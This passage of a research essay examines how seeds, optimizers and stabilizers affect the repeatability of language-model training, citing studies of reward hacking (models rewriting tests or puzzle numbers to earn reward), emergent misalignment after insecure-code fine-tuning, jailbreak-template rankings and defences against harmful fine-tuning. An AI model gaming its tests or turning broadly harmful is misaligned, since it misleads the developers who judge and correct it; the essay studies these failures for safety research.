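| 5 | 71 | 71 | 23 | 94 |
| 6 | 75 | 75 | 23 | 98 |
| 7 | 77 | 77 | 23 | 100 |

By round 7 every answer is correct, and nothing pushes the model back towards an even split. If chance had favoured programs instead, the model would have ended up using them 77 percent of the time, and the reward curve would have been identical.

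Without the effect of practice, the advantage from early luck would persist but would not tend to grow. If one strategy worked much better, training would usually favour it whatever happened in the first round. So chance should matter most when two strategies earn about the same reward, as using the red or green colour channel did for the maze agents.

### Limiting each update

Most algorithms collect a batch of answers and take several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with this by comparing the new and old probabilities of each token:

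$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \text{objective} = \min\big(w_t A,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to token y_t after the prompt x and the earlier tokens, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive A from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further on the same batch does not. Clipping prevents sudden jumps, but the next batch starts from the updated model, so many small steps can still move the model far from where it began. In the example, clipping would slow the drift towards words without reversing it.

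A penalty for moving away from the starting model has a more direct bearing on repeatability, because every run has the same point of reference:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a single best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

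In the best solution, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. In the example, that means an even split once both methods work perfectly. But the penalty for departing from an even split is small. A 77:23 split has a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from an even one, which at λ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.015, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training may well stop before this penalty has had much effect.

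Another stabilizer, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group. This keeps updates at a similar scale even when different tasks have very different rewards. It also gives rare successes a strong push. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.6, whereas if four are correct, each gets an advantage of 1.

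When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, give this as one reason GRPO did not improve their model. On prompts where it was confidently wrong, every sampled answer made the same mistake, so there was no better answer to reinforce. Even a bad habit can therefore be hard to remove once it appears in every sampled answer.

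GRPO still uses PPO's token ratios, and each of these depends on a single sampled token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the resulting noise builds up over long answers and can make a model collapse. They often could not rescue a collapsed run even by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

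$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. If one token in a 10,000-token answer doubles in probability, that token's own ratio is 2, but s is only about 1.00007.

GSPO helps most with mixture-of-experts models. In one with 30 billion weights, a single update changed about 10 percent of the experts that the router chose for the same answer, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO trained this model properly only when engineers forced the model to reuse the earlier choice of experts, while GSPO trained it steadily without that step.

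### When two programs disagree

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train on them with another. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{generator}}(y_t)$$

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the harm this does using a generator built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. With an ordinary generator, δ was tiny for most tokens but close to 1 for a few, where the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

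They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights twice, changing only the generator. With the ordinary generator, the training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the matching generator, it kept rising and reached 0.753. This may be because the mismatch pushes some token probabilities the wrong way. In a test on a model with 1.7 billion weights, it made 17.3 percent of them move opposite to the direction the reward should have moved them early in training, while none did when the programs matched.

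A matching generator is slower, so many developers correct for the mismatch instead. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by

$$\min\left(e^{\delta_t},\ \tau\right)$$

where the limit τ stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the update. The limit reduces noise at the price of some bias, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the smaller model, truncation worked almost as well as exact matching when the researchers also discarded answers with a large total mismatch.

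*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes the simpler change of replacing bfloat16 with FP16, which rounds most numbers eight times more finely. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), using FP16 in both programs greatly reduces the disagreement. Another option is to use the generator's recorded probabilities as π_old. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a large training run, combines this with GSPO, which should tolerate small token-level errors better than GRPO.

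The researchers who studied the mismatch repeated their experiment on the smaller model with three seeds, and training with the matching generator was stable each time. Removing the mismatch therefore seems to make successful training more repeatable, much as bias correction did for BERT. The researchers measured rewards and scores on maths problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the models also behaved alike in other ways.

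### Repeating the same training

The most reassuring evidence comes from *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with 35 billion weights to improve machine-learning code. The researchers ran reinforcement learning three times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, varying the task order and the sampling of the model's answers. The three resulting models succeeded in 69.2, 68.0 and 68.8 percent of attempts on tasks like those in training, and in 48, 47 and 49 percent on less familiar tasks.

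With a simpler reward, the success rates on familiar tasks were 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent. The choice of reward changed success by about 20 percentage points, and the seed changed it by about 1. For the repeated runs, Yu and colleagues report only success rates, which could match even if the models solved different tasks or used different strategies.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. Scores from three training runs of a model with 8 billion weights differed only slightly more than scores from repeated tests of a single model, although one run used a different learning rate.

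In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to solve programming-contest problems, and also looked at how the models failed. They compared a lenient reward, based only on tests with small inputs that a slow program could pass, with a strict reward that included large inputs. The strict reward led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. The share of hard problems solved hardly changed.

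The same trade-off between slow programs and wrong answers appeared across random seeds at both model sizes, probably because the reward acted on it directly. Measuring only the solve rate would have missed this trade-off.

Mendi and Bent measured something that their main reward did not control. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to follow a group conversation and decide when to speak and when to stay silent. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and they tested whether the decision really depended on it. In one condition they cut off the second half of the reasoning. In another they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text. They then calculated the dependence gap:

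$$\text{gap} = P(\text{decision changes with filler}) - P(\text{decision changes with half the reasoning})$$

A positive gap means that filler changed more decisions than cutting the reasoning in half did, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3 percent of decisions and cutting changed 27.7 percent, a gap of about 12.6 percentage points.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
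|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decision, with a bonus if it depended on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the plain reward, the gap changed sign between seeds. Each of the three results was statistically significant within its own run, so noise in the test probably doesn't explain the change. A developer who planned to supervise such a model by reading its reasoning could have reached opposite conclusions from two runs of the same training method.

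The bonus may have made the sign more consistent, but three runs per reward are too few to tell. The plain-reward runs differed by up to 0.18, while the averages for the two rewards differed by only 0.056. Mendi and Bent also trained only a small set of added weights, and neither reward clearly improved the model's decisions. Longer or more successful training might produce a different spread between runs.

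### Rewarding answers at random

An experiment with random rewards shows most clearly what chance can do. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, on arithmetic word problems. A coin flip decided whether each answer earned a reward, regardless of whether it was correct.

One experiment compared a checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage with one from slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In each of 16 paired runs, both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards. One of the two checkpoints had written all the answers in advance.

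| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average change (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint learned more from the same material. Mao and colleagues suggest that it already had arithmetic skills it rarely used, and that random rewards sometimes pushed it towards using them. This fits the evidence from safety training that the base model strongly affects what later training does.

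The seed also mattered a great deal. When the later checkpoint wrote its own answers during training, four of eight runs with random rewards ended at 59.0 to 77.5 percent accuracy. The average gain across all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four gained almost nothing on average. This resembles the feedback in the two-method example, because chance determined which answers training reinforced.

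Results depend less on chance when the rewards are real. When Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the earlier checkpoint improved greatly with all four seeds, but its final accuracy still ranged from 61.5 to 90.5 percent, a far wider spread than in *MLToolBench*. Some runs may have been further along than others, because this checkpoint started at 2.5 percent and had only 500 steps to improve. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, started from a model that had already learned the task from demonstrations.

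### Reward models trained from different seeds

For tasks with no automatic test, developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score new answers. This adds another source of variation, because retraining the reward model can change what the language model learns to do.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, up to 3 billion weights. At each size, they pretrained five networks from different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. On familiar data, the 25 models in each group were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

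The reward models agreed much less about new answers. The researchers had a language model write 16 answers to a prompt and let each reward model pick the best. On two of the tasks, summarization and helpful dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, at every size. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good.

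But the reward models disagreed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used one of them to train a language model on the summary task. Training moved the summaries away from the data on which the reward models agreed. The effect was greatest when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. This is some of the best evidence that a stabilizer could make reinforcement learning more repeatable, because a stronger penalty keeps a model's answers where the choice of reward-model seed matters less. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing the behaviour of language models trained with different reward-model seeds and penalties.

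Combining the scores of several reward models also helped, especially if the models were pretrained with different random seeds. But combining scores could not correct mistakes that all the reward models made. For instance, language models trained to write factually accurate summaries wrote summaries that were too short.

### What a reward curve can hide

A steady reward curve is a poor guide to whether a model will behave as intended, because the model may be earning its reward by unintended means, which is called reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a number puzzle whose solution the model writes into a code file. A second file tests the solution. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the puzzle's numbers. The researchers recorded both the reward and whether the model had really solved the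 puzzle.

Of eight existing models, two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 worked answers from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. Most of the larger ones then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated in 96 percent of its final answers. The reward kept rising while the true success rate collapsed.

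*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same divergence when a language model grades the answers during training. The step at which reward hacking began varied widely between experiments, so a developer who stopped training at a fixed step might miss hacking that was about to start.

A falling reward is more informative because it shows that something has gone wrong, but the problem may not appear in other standard measurements. In one run with mismatched programs, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual estimates of how far each update moved the model barely changed.

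No published study appears to count how many seeds of one language-model recipe develop reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues compared different models and training data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small study of reward hacking in a simulated environment, relied mostly on single runs and lists the lack of repeated seeds as a gap in its evidence. Counting seeds would be most useful for recipes between Khalifa and colleagues' extremes, where a model sometimes discovers the cheat by chance. Training will reinforce the cheat if the model finds it early, but a model that first becomes good at the real task may rarely try anything else.

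## Can a stable recipe reliably produce bad values?

A training recipe is repeatable if it strongly favours one solution, even a bad one. The favoured solution depends on the data and the architecture, but also on techniques that engineers adopt for speed and stability, including the optimizer.

### How the optimizer affects the solution

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by their speed. The loss of a neural network has many low points, so two optimizers can reach solutions that behave differently. Speed would be all that mattered if the loss were shaped like a single bowl, because every good optimizer would reach the same lowest point. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimizers for the kind of solution they lead to, as researchers already do with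 architectures.

A classifier with two weights can show the effect. Suppose it labels an input (x₁, x₂) positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and both weights start at zero. The training data are a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1). The gradient for the first weight is always twice the gradient for the second, so gradient descent ends with weights in the ratio 2:1. Adam cancels out the size of each weight's gradient, so it moves both weights equally and ends with a ratio of 1:1. Both classifiers label the training data correctly. But for a new input at (3, −4), gradient descent's classifier gives a positive label in every run (2 × 3 − 4 = 2), while Adam's gives a negative label in every run (3 − 4 = −1).

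Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a more general version of this. They studied the margin, which measures how clearly a network classifies its hardest training example:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \; y_i \, f\!\left(x_i;\, \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert}\right)$$

where f is the network's output, y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the correct label, and dividing by ‖θ‖ scales the weights to size 1. Training tends towards solutions that meet the conditions for a largest margin, but "size" means something different for each optimizer. For gradient descent it is the ordinary length of the list of weights, and for Adam it is the largest single weight. For Muon it is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proof assumes a falling learning rate and weights that settle into a fixed direction, so it describes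 the end of a long training run better than the middle of one.

Pascanu and colleagues also give experimental examples, which they compare to thought experiments. In one, small networks learned three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW. This held even though the researchers tuned each optimizer separately.

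### The dispute over Muon

Several of the largest open models use Muon, so its biases matter more than most. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that it lacks a useful one. Gradient descent has a simplicity bias, meaning that it learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones later. In a simplified network, it learns a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns every pattern at the same rate, so by time t it has learned pattern k to a strength of

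$$\sigma_k(t) = \min(t^2,\, s_k)$$

Suppose the data contain patterns of strength 4 and 1. Gradient descent learns the strong pattern in a quarter of the time it needs for the weak one, so for a while the network relies on the strong pattern alone. Simplified Muon finishes learning the weak pattern first, at t = 1, when it has learned a quarter of the strong one. It finishes learning the strong one at t = 2.

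To see the effect in a real network, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. A network could then find the right label from either the shape or the pixel. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with SGD followed the shape more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. But when the researchers made the pixel bright enough, it became the strongest pattern, and Muon did better than SGD at recognizing digits without the pixel, so neither optimizer is better in general at ignoring misleading features.

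In another test, a network had to translate four items between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the other 35, while the one trained with simplified Muon mostly did not. Under gradient descent, a representation that many pairings share grows fastest because it receives updates from all of them. Simplified Muon removes this advantage, and Dragutinović and colleagues reason that the result then depends on other conditions, such as the random initial weights. If they are right, an optimizer that trains faster could also make what a network learns depend more on the random seed. They did not compare seeds, but they found that Adam lacks the simplicity bias too, and in Kwok and colleagues' experiment, copies of a network trained with Adam were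 less alike than copies trained with SGD.

SGD also generalized better in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added layer normalization, feed-forward layers or the usual loss for language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about real language models. It suggests that normalization, which engineers add for stability, can change how a network generalizes, although the researchers also lowered SGD's learning rate in that test.

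Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a 124-million-weight language model on web text. They then tested the classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and snow, and the language model on text with typing errors. The table shows averages over three seeds. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

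| Model and measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged photographs | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged photographs | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | not tested | 39.7 | 37.9 |

The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.3 in every case, so the choice of optimizer usually mattered much more than the seed. The exception was Muon's lead over SGD on ResNet-18, which was about as small as the differences between seeds. Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same amount of training instead of stopping at the same loss, so some of Muon's lead may just reflect faster learning.

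The two papers mostly don't conflict. A blurred photograph is a damaged version of a familiar input, and a network that has learned many cues can use the ones the blur leaves intact. In the pixel test, one of the cues is misleading, so learning it does harm. The baselines also differ. Muon's clearest failures are in comparisons with SGD, while Ruan and colleagues compare it only with Adam in their language model experiments.

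They even agree that Muon spreads learning more widely. Ruan and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a layer's internal signals use:

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

where q_i is the share of the signals' total strength that lies along direction i. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while a 99:1 split gives 1.06. In the GPT-2 models the average across layers was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

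Shampoo had the opposite effect in Pascanu and colleagues' experiment, where it gave a lower effective rank than AdamW. This is odd because Shampoo is closely related to Muon. Gronich and Vardi note that Shampoo without its memory of past gradients makes the same update as simplified Muon. An optimizer's effect on what a network learns may therefore change with the task, and developers cannot safely predict it from the update rule. None of these studies measured anything like a value, but they make it likely that developers who change optimizers to improve training speed or stability sometimes also change what the model learns.

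### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a case in which training seems to tend toward a bad solution. A developer fine-tunes a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated questions. A team led by Jan Betley discovered this in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down and shooting them.

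The insecure code is ambiguous training data, like the geography questions. It fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the two. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets all represented general misalignment as the same direction in their internal vectors, so this fault is fairly repeatable. The researchers could make a model learn only the narrow behaviour, but they had to add a loss term based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ.

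The broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, since it reached a lower loss, and more stable, since small disturbances damaged it less. It also had more influence on how the model handles text like its pretraining data. One possible reason is that pretraining has already taught the model what harmful people are like, whereas the narrow solution needs both the bad behaviour and a limit on where to apply it.

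"Stable" here describes a solution rather than a training run, but the two may be connected. If a solution lies at the bottom of a valley with curvature h, moving a weight by δ raises the loss by ½hδ². A disturbance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 when h is 10 but only 0.005 when h is 1, so the flatter valley is more stable in this sense. Gradient descent also cannot settle in a valley if the learning rate is above 2/h. At a learning rate of 0.25, it would leave the sharper valley and stay in the flatter one. If narrow misalignment lies in the sharper valley, a recipe stable enough to use large steps could push every run towards broad misalignment. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture.

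### Changing the learning-rate schedule

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could lead to a better solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some runs used a cosine schedule, with or without restarts, and a warmup of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate in one of three patterns.

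A less thoroughly trained model will naturally be less misaligned, so the researchers looked for a run that had learned the financial advice better than another run and was still better aligned. Their measure is the largest such advantage between any two runs:

$$D = \max_{A,B:\; L_A < L_B} (S_A - S_B)$$

where L is a run's loss on the training data and S is its alignment score, which another language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if run A has a loss of 1.0 and a score of 34, and run B has a loss of 1.1 and a score of 30, their contribution is 4. A large D would suggest that some schedule had found a solution with the same narrow skill and less general harm.

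| Number of harmfulness questions in the test | Largest advantage in alignment score |
|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 4.1 |
| 320 | 1.5 |

The advantage shrank as the test grew, so most of it was noise. It was 4.1 points on 200 everyday questions. On the full set of 320 harmfulness questions, loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84. Runs that learned the bad advice less well stayed better aligned, and no schedule was an exception to this pattern.

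This is one of the few experiments to vary a stabilizing technique, warmup, and measure something close to values. A warmup 16 times as long did not lead to a clearly better solution. But the experiment compared schedules on only one model and one dataset, and it trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may have reached different solutions that were equally bad. The experiment compared schedules, so the results do not show whether longer warmup makes runs with different seeds more alike.

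### Stopping before the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is less common than it seems and comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained the same models on secure code as a control. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counted as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code.

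Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds tested, and three more met it with one seed. Six met it with neither, and the remaining model had results for only one seed, which showed no effect. The table gives the drop in alignment score for the five affected models.

| Model | Weights | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
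| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The seed probably matters less than the number of models with a significant drop on only one seed suggests. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with its first seed, though its drop was almost as large as one that was significant for Qwen3-235B. In all five models the score fell with both seeds, so the seed affected only the size of the drop. The second seed gave the larger drop every time. If the seed determined the order of the examples, one order may have been worse for all five models, but this is weak evidence because all five would agree by chance about one time in 16.

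The models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last one at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. In five of the seven affected runs, counting each combination of model and seed separately, the model at that checkpoint already had at least 90 percent of its final skill at writing insecure code. In the other two it had 75 and 87 percent, and the average over all seven was 93 percent.

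The safe stopping point varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who tested only the first seed and then stopped every later run at step 20 could still get a misaligned model, so each run needs its own checks. A checkpoint with no statistically significant drop may also have a small drop that the test missed.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This kept 97.7 percent of the skill and reduced the drop in alignment from 2.38 points to 0.56. The lower rate may have worked in much the same way as early stopping, by keeping the model closer to where it started.

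Early stopping failed on a different dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same test, and no checkpoint had both 90 percent of the skill and unharmed alignment. This is partly because the test includes questions about human safety, which are close to what the medical data teaches. Early stopping did better at preventing a loss of truthfulness, a side effect further from the training task, and worked in four of the six cases they analysed.

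These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. The financial advice in their study probably resembles the medical advice more than the code. They also looked only for better alignment at an equal or lower loss. Stopping early leaves the loss slightly higher, but with insecure code the model has already learned most of the skill by then.

### When every copy has the same fault

A fault that appears in every run is easier to study and correct. With a suitable test, a developer can find it by training one model, but would have to train 22 to have a 90 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in only one run in ten. The developer can also change the recipe, retrain once and see whether the fault has gone. Researchers were able to find the narrow solution and the safe checkpoints partly because some models became misaligned so reliably.

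It is hard to know what to test for. Disagreement between runs can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. If two of the six geography models correct a user's mistake and four repeat it, a developer who compares their answers will notice. But if all six repeat it, the developer will see no difference and may even find the agreement reassuring. Emergent misalignment was this kind of surprise, since experts surveyed before its publication failed to predict it.

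Shared faults also make it more likely that many models are faulty at once. Suppose ten companies each train one model, and each model has a 30 percent chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, three models will have one on average, and the chance that all ten do is about six in a million. If all ten use the same recipe and the fault comes from the recipe, the average is still three, but there is a 30 percent chance that every model is faulty. Users could not then switch to a sound model, and a company that used one model to check another's work would have a checker with the same fault. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this on a small scale with reward models, where combining several did not correct the mistakes they all made.

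Companies' training recipes differ, but they share many parts. Ruan and colleagues list models from Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM among those trained with Muon, so any bad tendency that comes from Muon could appear in all three. Using a different optimizer or architecture for a model's checker might protect against such faults. It would do less against faults that come from the data, since training on the medical advice misaligned models from four different families.

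## What do tests of one trained model say about the next?

Testing a model can show that this model is safe. To show that a recipe produces safe models, developers have to train and test several, because tests of one model don't measure how much the next would differ. Suppose a company trains the geography model once and happens to get a version that corrects users' mistakes. Good tests will confirm this, and the company can release the model. But if it assumes the same recipe will produce another such model, it will probably be wrong, since the models from four of the six runs repeated the mistakes.

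A company that releases only one model might seem not to need the broader claim. That would be true if its tests caught every fault. Suppose instead that a share p of runs produces a faulty model, the tests catch a faulty model with probability d, and every sound model passes. The chance that a model is faulty although it passed is

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

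If the tests catch 90 percent of faulty models, a model that passes still has a 1.1 percent chance of being faulty when one training run in ten goes wrong, and a 9.1 percent chance when half of them do. Retraining until a model passes doesn't lower these figures, because they already apply to models that passed. So the reliability of the training recipe matters even to someone who cares about only one model.

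### How many runs would reveal a rare fault?

If runs are independent and a share p of them goes wrong, the chance that n runs all turn out well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad run, a developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of runs that go wrong | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |

These figures assume that the developer recognizes every bad model. If the tests catch only half of them, the last figure rises to 2,995. Even the 512 maze agents had only a 63 percent chance of including one with an oddity that occurs in one run in 512.

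The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n good runs. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. It is 9.5 percent after thirty good runs, 63 percent after three, and 95 percent after one.

Developers usually know more than this calculation assumes. If a behaviour, such as answer length or reasoning in Greek, is close to what the training examples show, they have good reason to expect it in the next run too. A few runs are also enough to roughly estimate a score that varies smoothly around an average. The large numbers of runs are needed for rare outcomes that look nothing like the typical run.

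### Comparing two methods with one model each

Researchers comparing two training recipes often want to know only which is better on average. This takes far fewer runs, but one run of each is often too few. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of two pretraining datasets and checked whether the safer model came from the dataset whose six models were safer on average. The order was wrong in 23.4 percent of comparisons. This probably understates the problem, since each single model also counted towards its dataset's average.

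The errors were common because the datasets differed so little. Their average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, while an estimate of one dataset's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

Suppose two datasets really differ by 3 points. With one model from each, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the less safe dataset will look safer 27 percent of the time. With three models from each, this falls to 14 percent. It takes eight models from each to bring it below 5 percent.

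Rankings of attacks carry over even less well. Chang and colleagues found which of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on each model. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data had the same best template in only 27 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent for models that shared a base model. The differences in the remaining third of pairs with a shared base reflect the post-training seed and noise, as each template's score came from only 5 to 24 prompts.

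Large leads reversed less often than small ones, but they still reversed sometimes. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25.3 percent of the time on a separately pretrained model and 2.2 percent of the time on a model with the same base. A developer who blocks only the few attacks that worked best on the current model may therefore leave the next model open to others.

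Kirouane and Petrocheilos lost weeks to this kind of noise. Their Greek reasoning models scored no better than the originals, so they assumed that the training data was at fault and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed, and its score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. They then calculated how many seeds each version would need:

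$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the real difference between the versions. The two constants give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With σ at 4.4 points, their largest effect, 6.3 points, needed about 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points needed about 40. They could afford neither. The numbers are rough, because they estimated σ from only three runs.

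### A safeguard that depended on the seed

When researchers compare safeguards, one method's lead in a single seed can also be misleading. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights on harmful examples, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make this harder. Its method, BECON, is designed to hinder training on harmful data, whereas stabilizing techniques make training easier. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate, so gradient descent makes slow progress along much flatter directions. BECON increases this difference in curvature for harmful data and also shrinks the harmful gradients near the released weights.

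Nguyen and colleagues first compared BECON with an older method, RepNoise, using one seed. RepNoise did much better against two of the attacks, so they repeated those two tests with more seeds. The table shows the percentage of answers to malicious questions that an automatic judge classed as harmful after the attack.

| Attack | Safeguard | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
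|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the harmful data | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

RepNoise's lead came entirely from the first seed. Against the second attack, the two methods were about equal on average, but RepNoise allowed harmful answers about 10 percent of the time with one seed and over 40 percent with the others. A developer who had tested only the first model would have greatly overestimated the protection RepNoise provides.

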